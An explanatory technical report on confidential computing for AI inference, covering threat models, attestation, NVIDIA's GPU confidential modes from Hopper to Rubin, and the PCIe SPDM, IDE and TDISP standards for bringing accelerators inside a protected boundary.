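# Confidential computing for AI inference on accelerators, and the standards being written for it

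## What confidential inference protects, and from whom

Confidential inference is a way of running a trained AI model so that the operator of the computer cannot read users' prompts, the model's answers, or the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training). It relies on confidential computing, a set of hardware features that block the rest of the machine from accessing a running program's memory. Engineers built those features for general-purpose processors (CPUs). Large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover the accelerator too.

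### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Data at rest is stored on a disk, data in transit is moving across a network, and data in use is in memory while a program works on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, points out in its introductory white paper that encryption is routine on disks and networks but much rarer in memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, describes inference as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, that each require the actual values of the prompt and the weights. So while the model runs, the prompt, the weights and the answer are all readable somewhere in the machine.

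Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The server belongs to somebody else, and a program called the hypervisor divides its hardware among the virtual machines. The provider can read a virtual machine's memory without restriction, however well the customer encrypts disks and connections, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The customer has to trust the hardware and its firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor, and the orchestration system that assigns work to servers.

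### A hospital and a rented model

Suppose a hospital pays to use one company's model, running on a second company's cloud, to summarise a patient's record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the hospital the data owner, the company that built the model the model owner, and the cloud company the service provider. The hospital wants to hide the record and the summary from both companies. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and its architecture (how its operations are arranged) from the service provider and from customers. The service provider has no secret of its own at stake, but it wants to assure the other two that it cannot see theirs. Sometimes one firm fills two roles, as when a developer serves its own model from its own data centre.

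On an ordinary server, these are the people and programs that could read the record on its way to the model:

| Where the record is | Condition | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| On the network | Encrypted | Nobody without the session keys |
| At the provider's front end, if the encrypted connection ends there | Readable | Staff who run the front end, and anyone who has broken into it |
| In the server's main memory, while the serving software prepares the prompt | Readable | The host operating system, the hypervisor and their administrators; the model owner's staff, if they can log in to the virtual machine; another customer who breaks out of a neighbouring virtual machine; someone with physical access to the memory |
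| On the link to the accelerator | Readable | Software that controls the host; a device that someone has attached to the link |
| In the accelerator's memory | Readable | Anyone who can turn on debugging features such as memory dumps |
| In logs and backups | Encrypted on disk | Whoever holds the disk keys |

The summary returns by the same path. The serving software also keeps data derived from the record, because it stores the model's intermediate results in a "key-value cache" to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt for every word of the answer. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a proposal for isolating users' data from the serving software, describes how the software moves that cache into the CPU's memory when the accelerator runs short of memory. For OPT-13B, an older open model, the cache takes about 400 kilobytes per token (a word or a piece of one), so a record of 2,000 tokens would produce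 about 800 megabytes of cached data.

### Why not keep the data encrypted throughout

Fully homomorphic encryption, a mathematical method for computing on encrypted values, would make most of that table irrelevant. The hospital would encrypt the record, the server would run the model on the ciphertext, and only the hospital could decrypt the result. Nobody would need to trust the server's hardware or software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set the method aside in June 2025 as too immature for AI inference at scale. The latest figures are far better than those of a few years ago, but they still support that judgement.

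CKKS, an encryption scheme that suits language models, offers only addition, multiplication and rotation of encrypted lists of numbers. Every other function in the model needs a polynomial approximation, and after a limited number of multiplications a ciphertext needs a compute-intensive refresh, called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,890 refreshes to process one 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. (The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion.) This took 62 seconds on eight H100 GPUs, against 0.03 seconds on one H100 without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since cut the time to 25.3 seconds on eight H100s and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s. On a single H100 it took 94.5 seconds, roughly three thousand times as long as without encryption.

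Generating the answer is slower still. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents the first system to run the whole generation loop under CKKS on a GPU server. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, each further token took 544 seconds. For Llama-3-8B with a context of only 32 tokens, the projected time for the refreshes alone is 0.44 hours per token.

The method faces obstacles besides speed. Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the server holds the weights in plaintext, so the method would protect the hospital but not a model owner who distrusts the cloud. It also would not assure the hospital that the server had run the right computation.

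### Trusted execution environments

Data must become readable to be processed, and confidential computing is meant to control where that happens. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated region of a processor whose memory and execution the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter. The Consortium's definition requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot see or change the data inside, or change the code.

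According to ANSSI, the processor fetches encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, processes it inside the chip, and encrypts the results before returning them to memory. The key stays in hardware, where no software can reach it, not even privileged software.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected only part of a program, so developers had to split their applications in two. SGX also did not support GPUs. Chip makers then turned to the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE under its own encryption key. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA all work this way. Existing software runs in them unmodified, which makes them the natural starting point for serving a large model.

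That convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the hospital's record, this base includes the chips and their firmware, the operating system inside the virtual machine, and the serving software. In principle it excludes the host operating system and the hypervisor, but ANSSI found that cloud companies often put their own start-up firmware inside the customer's virtual machine, where the customer can neither replace nor inspect it.

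### Attestation and measurement

The hospital gains little from a TEE if it has to take the cloud company's word that one is running. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Mike Bursell (2025), the Consortium's executive director, imagines asking a colleague in the audience, whom he does not trust, to run a program in a TEE. The colleague replies that he has done so, but Bursell has no more reason to believe him than before.

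Attestation replaces the colleague's word with a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the hardware and the software it has loaded. The hospital's verifier, the program or service that checks such statements, first sends the hardware a new random challenge. The hardware returns measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the loaded firmware, software or configuration, and signs them together with the challenge using a key that the verifier can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the response includes its challenge so that nobody can replay an old response, and compares the measurements with known-good hashes, called reference values. If they match, the hospital sends the record.

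In AI governance, "attestation" is also used more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in the research institute's AI security guide, applies the word to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Hardware attestation covers none of these. A matching hash shows that a particular program was loaded, but somebody still has to read that program to learn whether it logs prompts.

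Buyers can easily get isolation without attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that a confidential virtual machine that nobody attests does not meet the definition of confidential computing, although it does raise a barrier against the host. It also acknowledges that measurements mostly describe the state at launch. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the serving software an hour later, attestation will not reveal the attack.

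### Hiding the data, hiding the model

A service can use confidential computing to protect the prompts and answers, the model's weights and architecture, or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data confidentiality and model confidentiality as independent aims, with separate designs.

To keep the data confidential, the encrypted connection has to end inside the TEE. If it ends at the provider's front end, which then passes the text to a TEE, the provider has already seen the record. The hospital also needs some way to audit the software inside the TEE. Without one, it may be safe from the cloud company, but it has to trust the model owner.

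To protect a model, its owner encrypts the stored weights and has the decryption key released only to software it has approved. The owner can then deploy the model in another company's cloud or on a customer's premises without handing over a readable copy. Theft is a further concern when a model has dangerous capabilities.

A service can protect the model's weights without protecting users' prompts, or the reverse. A developer might shield its weights from the cloud company while still reading every prompt. A service built on freely downloadable weights has no model to hide but may still hide the prompts. The hospital therefore learns little from the label "confidential" unless it also knows what the service hides and from whom.

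### The threat model

A threat model sets out which attackers a system should withstand. The Consortium aims to make reading a TEE from outside no longer "economically or logically viable". It says it does not offer absolute security, and acknowledges that states and some academic institutions weigh the costs differently from other attackers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers used to plan for attackers in ordinary programs and on a limited set of external interfaces. Inside a confidential virtual machine, the operating system must also distrust the hypervisor and the devices it presents.

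The Consortium's list of in-scope threats covers attacks by software on the host, attacks on the protocols that carry attestations and data, and attacks on the cryptography. Attacks on cryptography have been a live concern since Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Software can switch to a new algorithm, but the Consortium considers it generally impractical to replace algorithms built into hardware. Basic physical attacks are also in scope, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips, monitoring a bus and plugging a hostile device into a port.

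Confidential inference is not designed to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope, or against tampering with the processor during manufacture. It also doesn't prevent denial of service. The cloud company can always switch the server off, in which case the hospital gets no summary but the record stays secret.

A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use. In the Consortium's example, a cryptographic routine performs one extra addition for every 1 in a secret key, so anyone who can record the chip's power use can read off the key. The Consortium assures confidentiality on the assumption that no exploitable side channel exists, and it divides responsibility for closing side channels among chip makers, other vendors and application developers. According to ANSSI, the chip makers'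 own threat models leave several known side channels unmitigated.

Sources conflict on whether secure hardware withstands physical attacks. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude these attacks from their security targets, and that hardware attacks have already extracted secret keys. The Consortium's 2026 paper also says that the technology does not stop all physical attacks, and it relies in part on the data centre's own security. Given this evidence, one vendor's claim, repeated on RAND's page, that secure hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access" is not credible. A given chip may also not provide every protection on the Consortium's list, and the Consortium warns of grey areas that vary with the silicon.

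ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence, for instance against other customers on the same server. It judges them insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, even though the technology's selling point is protection from the host. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or to run dedicated hardware in a controlled place. Users must trust the chip's manufacturer in every case, because anyone who obtained copies of the keys in its hardware could undermine the attestations that rely on them.

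### What would count as evidence

A company that sells confidential inference is in effect telling the hospital that nobody except the sender saw the record while the model processed it. The hospital cannot check this by watching the memory, so it needs to know what other kinds of evidence support the claim and how much of the claim each kind supports.

The Consortium suggests several grounds for trusting a TEE: evaluation by an independent laboratory, the vendor's own security statements, audits of open-source components, and certification by industry or standards bodies. ANSSI found in October 2025 that none of the CPU platforms of AMD, Arm and Intel had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. Users therefore had to rely on the vendors' documentation and the work of researchers who look for flaws.

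Using an accelerator adds a chip, a link and more firmware that the evidence has to cover. Design documents describe what the vendor intended, and reverse engineering can test parts of that description. Benchmarks help show whether the protection is practical, but not whether it works. A successful laboratory attack can refute a security claim about a particular chip, but a failed one proves little. Formal analysis can establish that a protocol is sound under stated assumptions, but not that the code implements it correctly. An audit of a live service comes closest to the hospital's situation because it can catch mistakes that no study of the chip would find, such as an enclave that an operator can start in debug mode. However, it covers only the version the auditors examined, and the service may have changed by the time the record arrives.

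## How a GPU is brought inside the protected boundary

A confidential virtual machine protects the hospital's record only while the CPU handles it. To reach the model on the GPU, the record has to cross a link called PCI Express (PCIe), so the link and the GPU also need protection.

NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. The feature left early access in February 2024, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2024). Much of what the public knows about it comes from NVIDIA's own white papers, articles and release notes, which describe the intended design, supported configurations and known faults but cannot show that the hardware behaves as described. They also sometimes describe features that the product does not yet support. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025) presented a mode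 that joins up to eight GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine (NVIDIA, 2025).

The main outside evidence is a reconstruction in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver (the software through which the virtual machine controls the GPU) to record its exchanges with the chip. They also intercepted calls from the closed parts and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. This method can show what the driver does and what crosses the link, but not what happens inside the GPU, where the firmware is closed, so the researchers had to infer the roles of the GPU's internal processors. They tested a single H100, attached to a virtual machine on AMD processors, and their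 results may not hold for later chips.

### Native support or a bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator. With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it in private memory, and encrypts the results before they leave. It also turns off debugging and measurement features while it works, and can attest to its own state. With bridging, the accelerator lacks these features or the operator does not use them, so the system attaches it to the CPU's TEE as an extension.

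Bridging can work in two ways. Hardware in the CPU, or the hypervisor, can reserve the accelerator for the TEE, for example by letting only certain processor cores reach it. Alternatively, the designer can treat the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Either way, data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". Access rules can keep other software away from the accelerator, but they can't stop a device on the link from reading the data. Such devices are easy to get. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that engineers commonly use PCIe analysers, which sit between the host and a card and record everything that passes.

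Native support also comes in two forms. In one, only the accelerator can decrypt the data, and the host passes the ciphertext along without needing a TEE. In the other, the CPU and the accelerator each have a TEE, and the CPU's TEE decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. The H100 uses the second form and works only with a confidential virtual machine, usually under AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. That virtual machine holds the keys and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into it has effectively broken the GPU's protection too.

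Researchers tried to protect GPUs before NVIDIA did. Gu and colleagues describe Graviton, a 2018 design that changed the GPU's command processor but ran only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. HIX, from 2019, changed the interconnect instead and did not protect against hardware attacks on the link or the GPU's memory. Only the manufacturer was well placed to add native support to a commercial GPU.

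### Starting the H100 in confidential mode

The host, which the hospital does not trust, controls whether the GPU starts in confidential mode. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, NVIDIA lists three settings: off, on, and a developer mode that re-enables performance counters. These counters help programmers find bottlenecks, but an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

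The host selects the GPU's confidential computing mode and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then erases the memory and any leftover state, enables a hardware firewall, and only then opens the PCIe link. The driver in the confidential virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificate and measurements before using it.

In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list as a known issue that this bit is already set in developer mode. Attestation would reveal the problem by failing, but a customer who skips it could send data to a GPU whose performance counters are on.

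#### Secure boot and the security processors

The H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip. Secure boot starts them in a fixed order, and each stage must verify NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. According to an NVIDIA engineer on a developer forum, the order is an external security controller (if the server has one), the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, and then the Secure Processor.

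The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from code in read-only memory. The driver then loads two firmware images into unprotected system memory and sends the FSP the address of the smaller one, with its hashes, public keys and signatures. The host could alter the images there, so the FSP copies the smaller image and verifies its signature before that image can run. The smaller image then copies the larger one into the GPU's memory, verifies it, and starts it on the GPU System Processor. This keeps out altered firmware but does not rule out flaws in NVIDIA's own firmware.

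The GPU System Processor initialises the GPU, manages its resources and responds to the driver's commands. The Secure Processor, known as SEC2, appears to set up the protected memory, produce the attestation report, verify signed commands and erase memory after use. Separate units called copy engines move data in bulk and have their own encryption hardware.

Sources disagree about which processor sets up confidential mode and attestation. A 2023 NVIDIA talk said it was the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents say it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but an auditor would still need to know which firmware to examine. The driver's code suggests that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor from Blackwell onwards, so NVIDIA may be moving more of the early work to SEC2.

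#### One session, many keys

Once the GPU System Processor's first firmware is running, the driver opens a session with it using SPDM, the standard by which a device proves its identity and agrees session keys. The two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives them a shared secret without ever sending it across the link. They derive all their other keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues found 44 derived keys on the H100:

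| Part of the GPU | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | 6 | Commands and replies, small memory transfers, and reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | Data and signed commands from the CPU, including commands to erase memory |
| Copy engines (8) | 32 | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for the operating system's drivers and ordinary programs |

The link uses AES-GCM, an encryption method that also attaches a tag to each message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags don't match, so the host cannot change the ciphertext unnoticed. A counter changes how each message is encrypted, so identical prompts produce different ciphertexts. The receiver relies on its own counter and ignores any value sent with the message. If the host resends a recorded message, the check fails because the counter has advanced.

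The counter has a limited range, and the two sides need a new key before it runs out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but according to the release notes from the same month, neither Blackwell GPUs nor the multi-GPU mode for Hopper supported this yet. In the Hopper mode, applications crash when the counter runs out, and customers have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

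### The firewall on host access

In an ordinary server, the host controls a GPU through windows in the host's address space, called base address registers (BARs). One window, BAR0, exposes the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. The host can also use these windows to read and write the GPU's main memory, which would hold the hospital's record.

In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to protected GPU memory and to most control registers. NVIDIA leaves some registers reachable because the host still has to manage the hardware, but it does not publish a list of which ones.

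Gu and colleagues measured how much remains visible. Their program played the part of a hostile host and read the H100's entire 16 MB BAR0 window in steps of 4 bytes, about 4.2 million reads in all. They ran it with confidential mode off and then on:

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
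| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable values fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall exists and hides most of what a host would normally see. It is unclear whether the remaining access is harmless, because NVIDIA has not documented most of the 1,042 fields. The researchers could explain at least one, a pointer the driver uses to detect new memory faults reported by the GPU. They have asked NVIDIA what the others are for.

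A field may return zero because the firewall hides it, because no register exists at that address, or because a reachable register contains zero. The host may therefore be able to reach more than 1,042 registers. The scan tested only reads, so it does not show whether a host could change the GPU's behaviour by writing to a register.

### Protected memory and the path of a prompt

The firewall guards what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. A small part remains unprotected. Once a compute engine (a unit that runs programs on the GPU) has accessed the protected region, the hardware confines it there, and any attempt to use memory outside the region causes a fault. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore cannot simply write the hospital's record to unprotected memory.

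Copy engines can move data across the boundary, but the hardware requires them to encrypt data leaving the protected region. When data enters, they must decrypt it and check its authentication tag.

The CPU stops the GPU from reading the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data moves between that memory and the GPU's protected memory through a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The buffer is ordinary memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared. The host can read everything in it, so only encrypted data should go there.

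The hospital's record would take this path:

1. The hospital's encrypted connection ends inside the confidential virtual machine. The serving software converts the text into tokens, which sit in memory that the CPU encrypts.
2. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on GPUs, encrypts the tokens with a copy engine's key for incoming data and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer.
3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag, and decrypts the tokens into the protected region.
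4. The compute engines run the model on the plaintext tokens. The model's weights are already in the protected region, having arrived by the same route.
5. As the model generates the summary, a copy engine encrypts the new tokens with its key for outgoing data and writes them to the staging buffer.
6. CUDA copies the ciphertext back into the virtual machine's private memory, checks it and decrypts it. The serving software turns the tokens into text and sends the summary to the hospital.

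The key-value cache follows the same route whenever the serving software moves it to the CPU's memory.

The evidence for this path is weaker than for the firewall. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's description. However, the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source, and they call their account of how CUDA handles user data "reasoned speculation". They could not confirm that every item CUDA sends is protected.

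#### Sending commands

The GPU needs instructions as well as data. Normally the CPU writes lists of commands into memory that both chips can use, then signals the GPU that work is waiting. If it did the same in confidential mode, the host could read or alter those lists.

Gu and colleagues worked out NVIDIA's solution for the part of the driver that moves memory pages between the CPU and the GPU. At start-up, the driver sends SEC2 a set of signed commands, which SEC2 verifies and uses to build 16 launch channels inside the protected region. Each channel alternates between two tasks. A fixed task fetches the next set of encrypted instructions from the staging buffer and decrypts it. The newly decrypted task then decrypts the actual command list and starts it on a copy engine. The host can read only the encrypted version, but some of the surrounding set-up and coordination data remains exposed.

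The researchers could again only infer that CUDA uses something similar for the commands that run the model itself. These extra steps add a small delay to every piece of work. NVIDIA says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an article about Blackwell, that this delay often slows inference more than the slower data transfer does.

When a program frees memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite that memory with zeros. When the customer shuts down the virtual machine, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware erases the memory again before the next customer can use it. The reset also erases the session keys.

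### The GPU's own memory is usually plaintext

According to NVIDIA's technical article, the H100's compute engines run "plaintext code on plaintext data" and its main memory is not encrypted. Descriptions of confidential computing often give the impression that data stays encrypted throughout. For instance, the FAQ on NVIDIA's current product page says that the technology "encrypts and protects data during execution", which is misleading for the H100.

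That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which NVIDIA mounts in the same package as the GPU chip. The firewall and the protected region block access by software. The connections between the chip and its memory run inside the package, so an attacker with ordinary physical tools can't reach them. Probing them would mean opening the package, with a high risk of destroying it, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model. The CPU encrypts its main memory because that memory usually sits on separate modules that are much easier to reach.

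The same holds for Blackwell's data-centre GPUs. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential inference, says the system encrypts the CPU's memory, the link between the CPU and the GPU, and, from Blackwell onwards, the links between GPUs. The GPU's cores and HBM stay in plaintext. Tinfoil explains the design by saying that an attacker may read anything outside the chip itself, but HBM is outside the chip and still unencrypted, so in practice NVIDIA's protected boundary is the package that holds both.

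One Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, is an exception. Its video memory is outside the GPU, and according to NVIDIA's release notes, the GPU encrypts traffic to and from that memory. This fits the reasoning behind the rest of the design, which is to add encryption where an attacker could reach the wires.

It is less clear whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its HBM. StorageReview, a trade publication, reports that Rubin systems encrypt data in transit on every bus, but encrypting the links between components does not imply that the memory is encrypted. NVIDIA says on its product page that Rubin "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean access control, encryption or both.

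Because GPU memory is unencrypted, the hospital relies on access controls to protect the record. If an attacker runs code inside the protected region or gets through the firewall, no further encryption protects it.

### Spreading a model across several GPUs

Many current models are too large for one GPU. NVIDIA's Blackwell benchmark uses a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the weights alone would nearly fill the memory of five 80 GB H100s, leaving little room for users' data. GPUs that share a model must exchange intermediate results, which derive from the prompt, for every token they produce.

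NVIDIA connects the GPUs in a server with fast links called NVLink, which run through switch chips. An attacker who can intercept traffic on the links or at the switches may be able to read or change the data. One defence is to use the staging-buffer method between GPUs too. As Gu and colleagues describe it, each pair of GPUs would share keys, and the sending GPU would encrypt its data and place it in the unprotected part of its own memory. The receiving GPU would copy the data and decrypt it into its own protected region. These steps add work to every exchange, and the GPUs exchange data constantly.

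*Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* introduces Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs (H100 or H200) and four switches to one confidential virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from the NVLink connections between GPUs to improve performance. Customers can use attestation to check the configuration of the GPUs and switches, but it does not prevent someone tapping the NVLink connections from reading the traffic.

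Protected PCIe therefore has native support between the CPU and each GPU, but its links between GPUs have the main weakness of a bridge. A hospital that asks whether a service uses "confidential H100s" should also ask how many GPUs run the model. If there is only one, the hospital's data should be encrypted on every link, but if there are eight, much of the data derived from its record crosses NVLink in plaintext.

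Blackwell closes this gap with encryption hardware in NVLink. The hardware encrypts and decrypts at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The feature reached customers after the chip did. According to a reply in the same thread, support for the B200 would come in a later release, and a user later reported eight B200s working with encrypted NVLink under driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

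GPUs joined in confidential mode also lose some functions. Multicast normally lets a GPU send data once for the switches to deliver to several others, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe. Encryption doesn't fully explain this, because Hopper's NVLink traffic is plaintext in Protected PCIe. Blackwell's confidential mode also lacks multicast, so serving software that relies on it to combine results has to use slower methods.

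When a model runs across several servers, their network cards can normally read GPU memory without going through the CPU, but the release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a study of one eight-GPU server, describes transfers between servers as structurally harder in confidential mode but does not measure them. The study also assumes the system is secure, so its results do not show whether NVLink encryption withstands attack.

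### From Hopper to Rubin

The main differences between the generations concern the links and the number of GPUs that one protected environment can hold:

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected environment | One, or eight with Protected PCIe | Up to eight | Up to 72 |
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers as of driver 590; hardware link encryption planned | Encrypted |
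| GPU–GPU traffic | Plaintext in Protected PCIe | Encrypted in hardware | Encrypted |
| GPU's main memory | Plaintext HBM | Plaintext HBM | Described as protected; encryption not specified |

Staging buffers have remained in use longer than NVIDIA's announcements suggested. Blackwell GPUs can in principle read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, under a set of PCIe rules called TDISP. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as already available in one part of their paper and as a future option in another. Gu and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's notes for driver 590, report that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with that driver. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link only in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Direct access would avoid copying data through staging buffers. It would also reduce the risk that a programmer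 forgets to encrypt something, because the software would no longer have to handle each kind of data separately.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protected environment from a server to a rack. NVIDIA says the system is now in full production. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network that joins them. A model that needs more than eight GPUs could then run without its data leaving the protected environment. But that environment includes far more chips and firmware that must be trusted, and the reconstruction of a single H100 offers little evidence about how they behave together.

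NVIDIA also offers confidential computing without virtual machines. It launched this option, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). AI developers can use it to run their models on dedicated servers owned by someone else. NVIDIA's product page says that the developers operate and verify these servers themselves and that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This suits a developer that wants to keep its weights from a cloud company. It protects the hospital less, because the developer controls the machine and could read the record unless another safeguard prevents it.

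## The interface specifications that would let any accelerator join

NVIDIA needs staging buffers because a confidential virtual machine, by default, keeps every device out of its private memory. In an ordinary server, a GPU or network card uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without the CPU copying each byte. But the host controls the devices in a rented server and could reprogram a GPU or present a fake one, so the virtual machine lets devices reach only the memory it has shared.

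Each vendor therefore has to build its own encrypted workaround. NVIDIA's involves dozens of keys, special hardware in the copy engines and closed-source software. A start-up with a new inference chip would have to build an equivalent, and outside researchers would have to examine it from scratch.

The PCIe specification describes a common alternative, in which the virtual machine checks a device before letting it access private memory. SPDM identifies the device, IDE encrypts the link, and TDISP governs when the device may access that memory. *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025), a set of Linux changes from the Intel engineer who maintains the shared code, describes TDISP as a way to extend a running virtual machine's trusted boundary to a device.

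The TEE Security Manager (TSM), on the CPU's side of the link, and the Device Security Manager (DSM), in the device, handle most of the security functions. The hospital has to trust both of them, but not the host operating system, which only carries messages between them.

### SPDM identifies the device

SPDM comes from DMTF, an industry standards body. The TSM and the device first agree on a protocol version, capabilities and cryptographic algorithms. The device then sends a chain of certificates leading back to its manufacturer, and signs fresh data to prove that it holds the matching private key. A key exchange sets up an encrypted session, through which the TSM can request measurements of the device's firmware.

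The messages travel through a mailbox in the device's configuration registers. Host software operates that mailbox, so it can delay or drop messages, but it cannot read or forge anything inside the session. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), Intel's proposed Linux code for link encryption, describes SPDM as creating trust over an untrusted path so that the two ends can exchange keys.

The H100 also uses SPDM, but its session is with NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine. Under TDISP, the TSM holds the session, and the virtual machine relies on the TSM's reports about the device.

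### IDE encrypts the link

A mailbox suits short control messages, not gigabytes of weights, so IDE protects the bulk data with encryption circuits at both ends of the link. The sender encrypts each packet's contents and attaches an authentication tag, and the receiver checks the tag and decrypts them. The serving software never has to handle ciphertext. Someone watching the link can still see when packets pass and how large they are.

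The TSM installs one set of keys in the root port, where the link leaves the CPU, and uses the SPDM session to give the device the matching set. Linux could in principle have done this itself, but Williams explains in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* that leaving it to the TSM lets a confidential virtual machine later ask the TSM to certify the device. The virtual machine could not rely on keys chosen by the host, because the host is outside its trusted boundary. Also, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to set keys in the root port.

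Encrypted connections are also limited in number. Each one takes up a slot in the device, in the root port, and in the host bridge that connects a group of ports to the CPU. A bridge may have only a few slots, while a server full of accelerators and network cards would need many.

Link encryption has some value without the rest of the scheme. Williams compares it to memory encryption, because it authenticates devices and may defeat an interposer, which is hardware inserted into the link to record traffic. But it does not protect the hospital from the host, because data must pass through memory that the host can read until the virtual machine admits the device.

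### TDISP decides when the device may enter

TDISP applies to an interface, which can be a whole device or one part of it. Many devices can present several "virtual functions" that each look like a separate device, so a cloud company could assign parts of one accelerator to different customers. Each interface is in one of four states:

| State | What the interface can do | How it leaves the state |
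|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Work as an ordinary device, using shared memory only; the host can change its settings | The virtual machine requests a lock |
| Locked | Nothing that involves protected memory; its security settings must stay fixed | The virtual machine accepts it or unlocks it |
| Running | Access the virtual machine's private memory | The virtual machine unlocks it, or a forbidden change causes an error |
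| Error | Nothing that involves protected memory | Software returns it to the unlocked state |

PCIe packets carry a marker, the T bit, that distinguishes protected memory requests from ordinary ones. According to *[PATCH 5/7] PCI/TSM*, a proposal for the Linux controls, a device in the locked state can neither issue nor accept requests with that bit set. If anyone changes a security-sensitive setting, the device moves to the error state.

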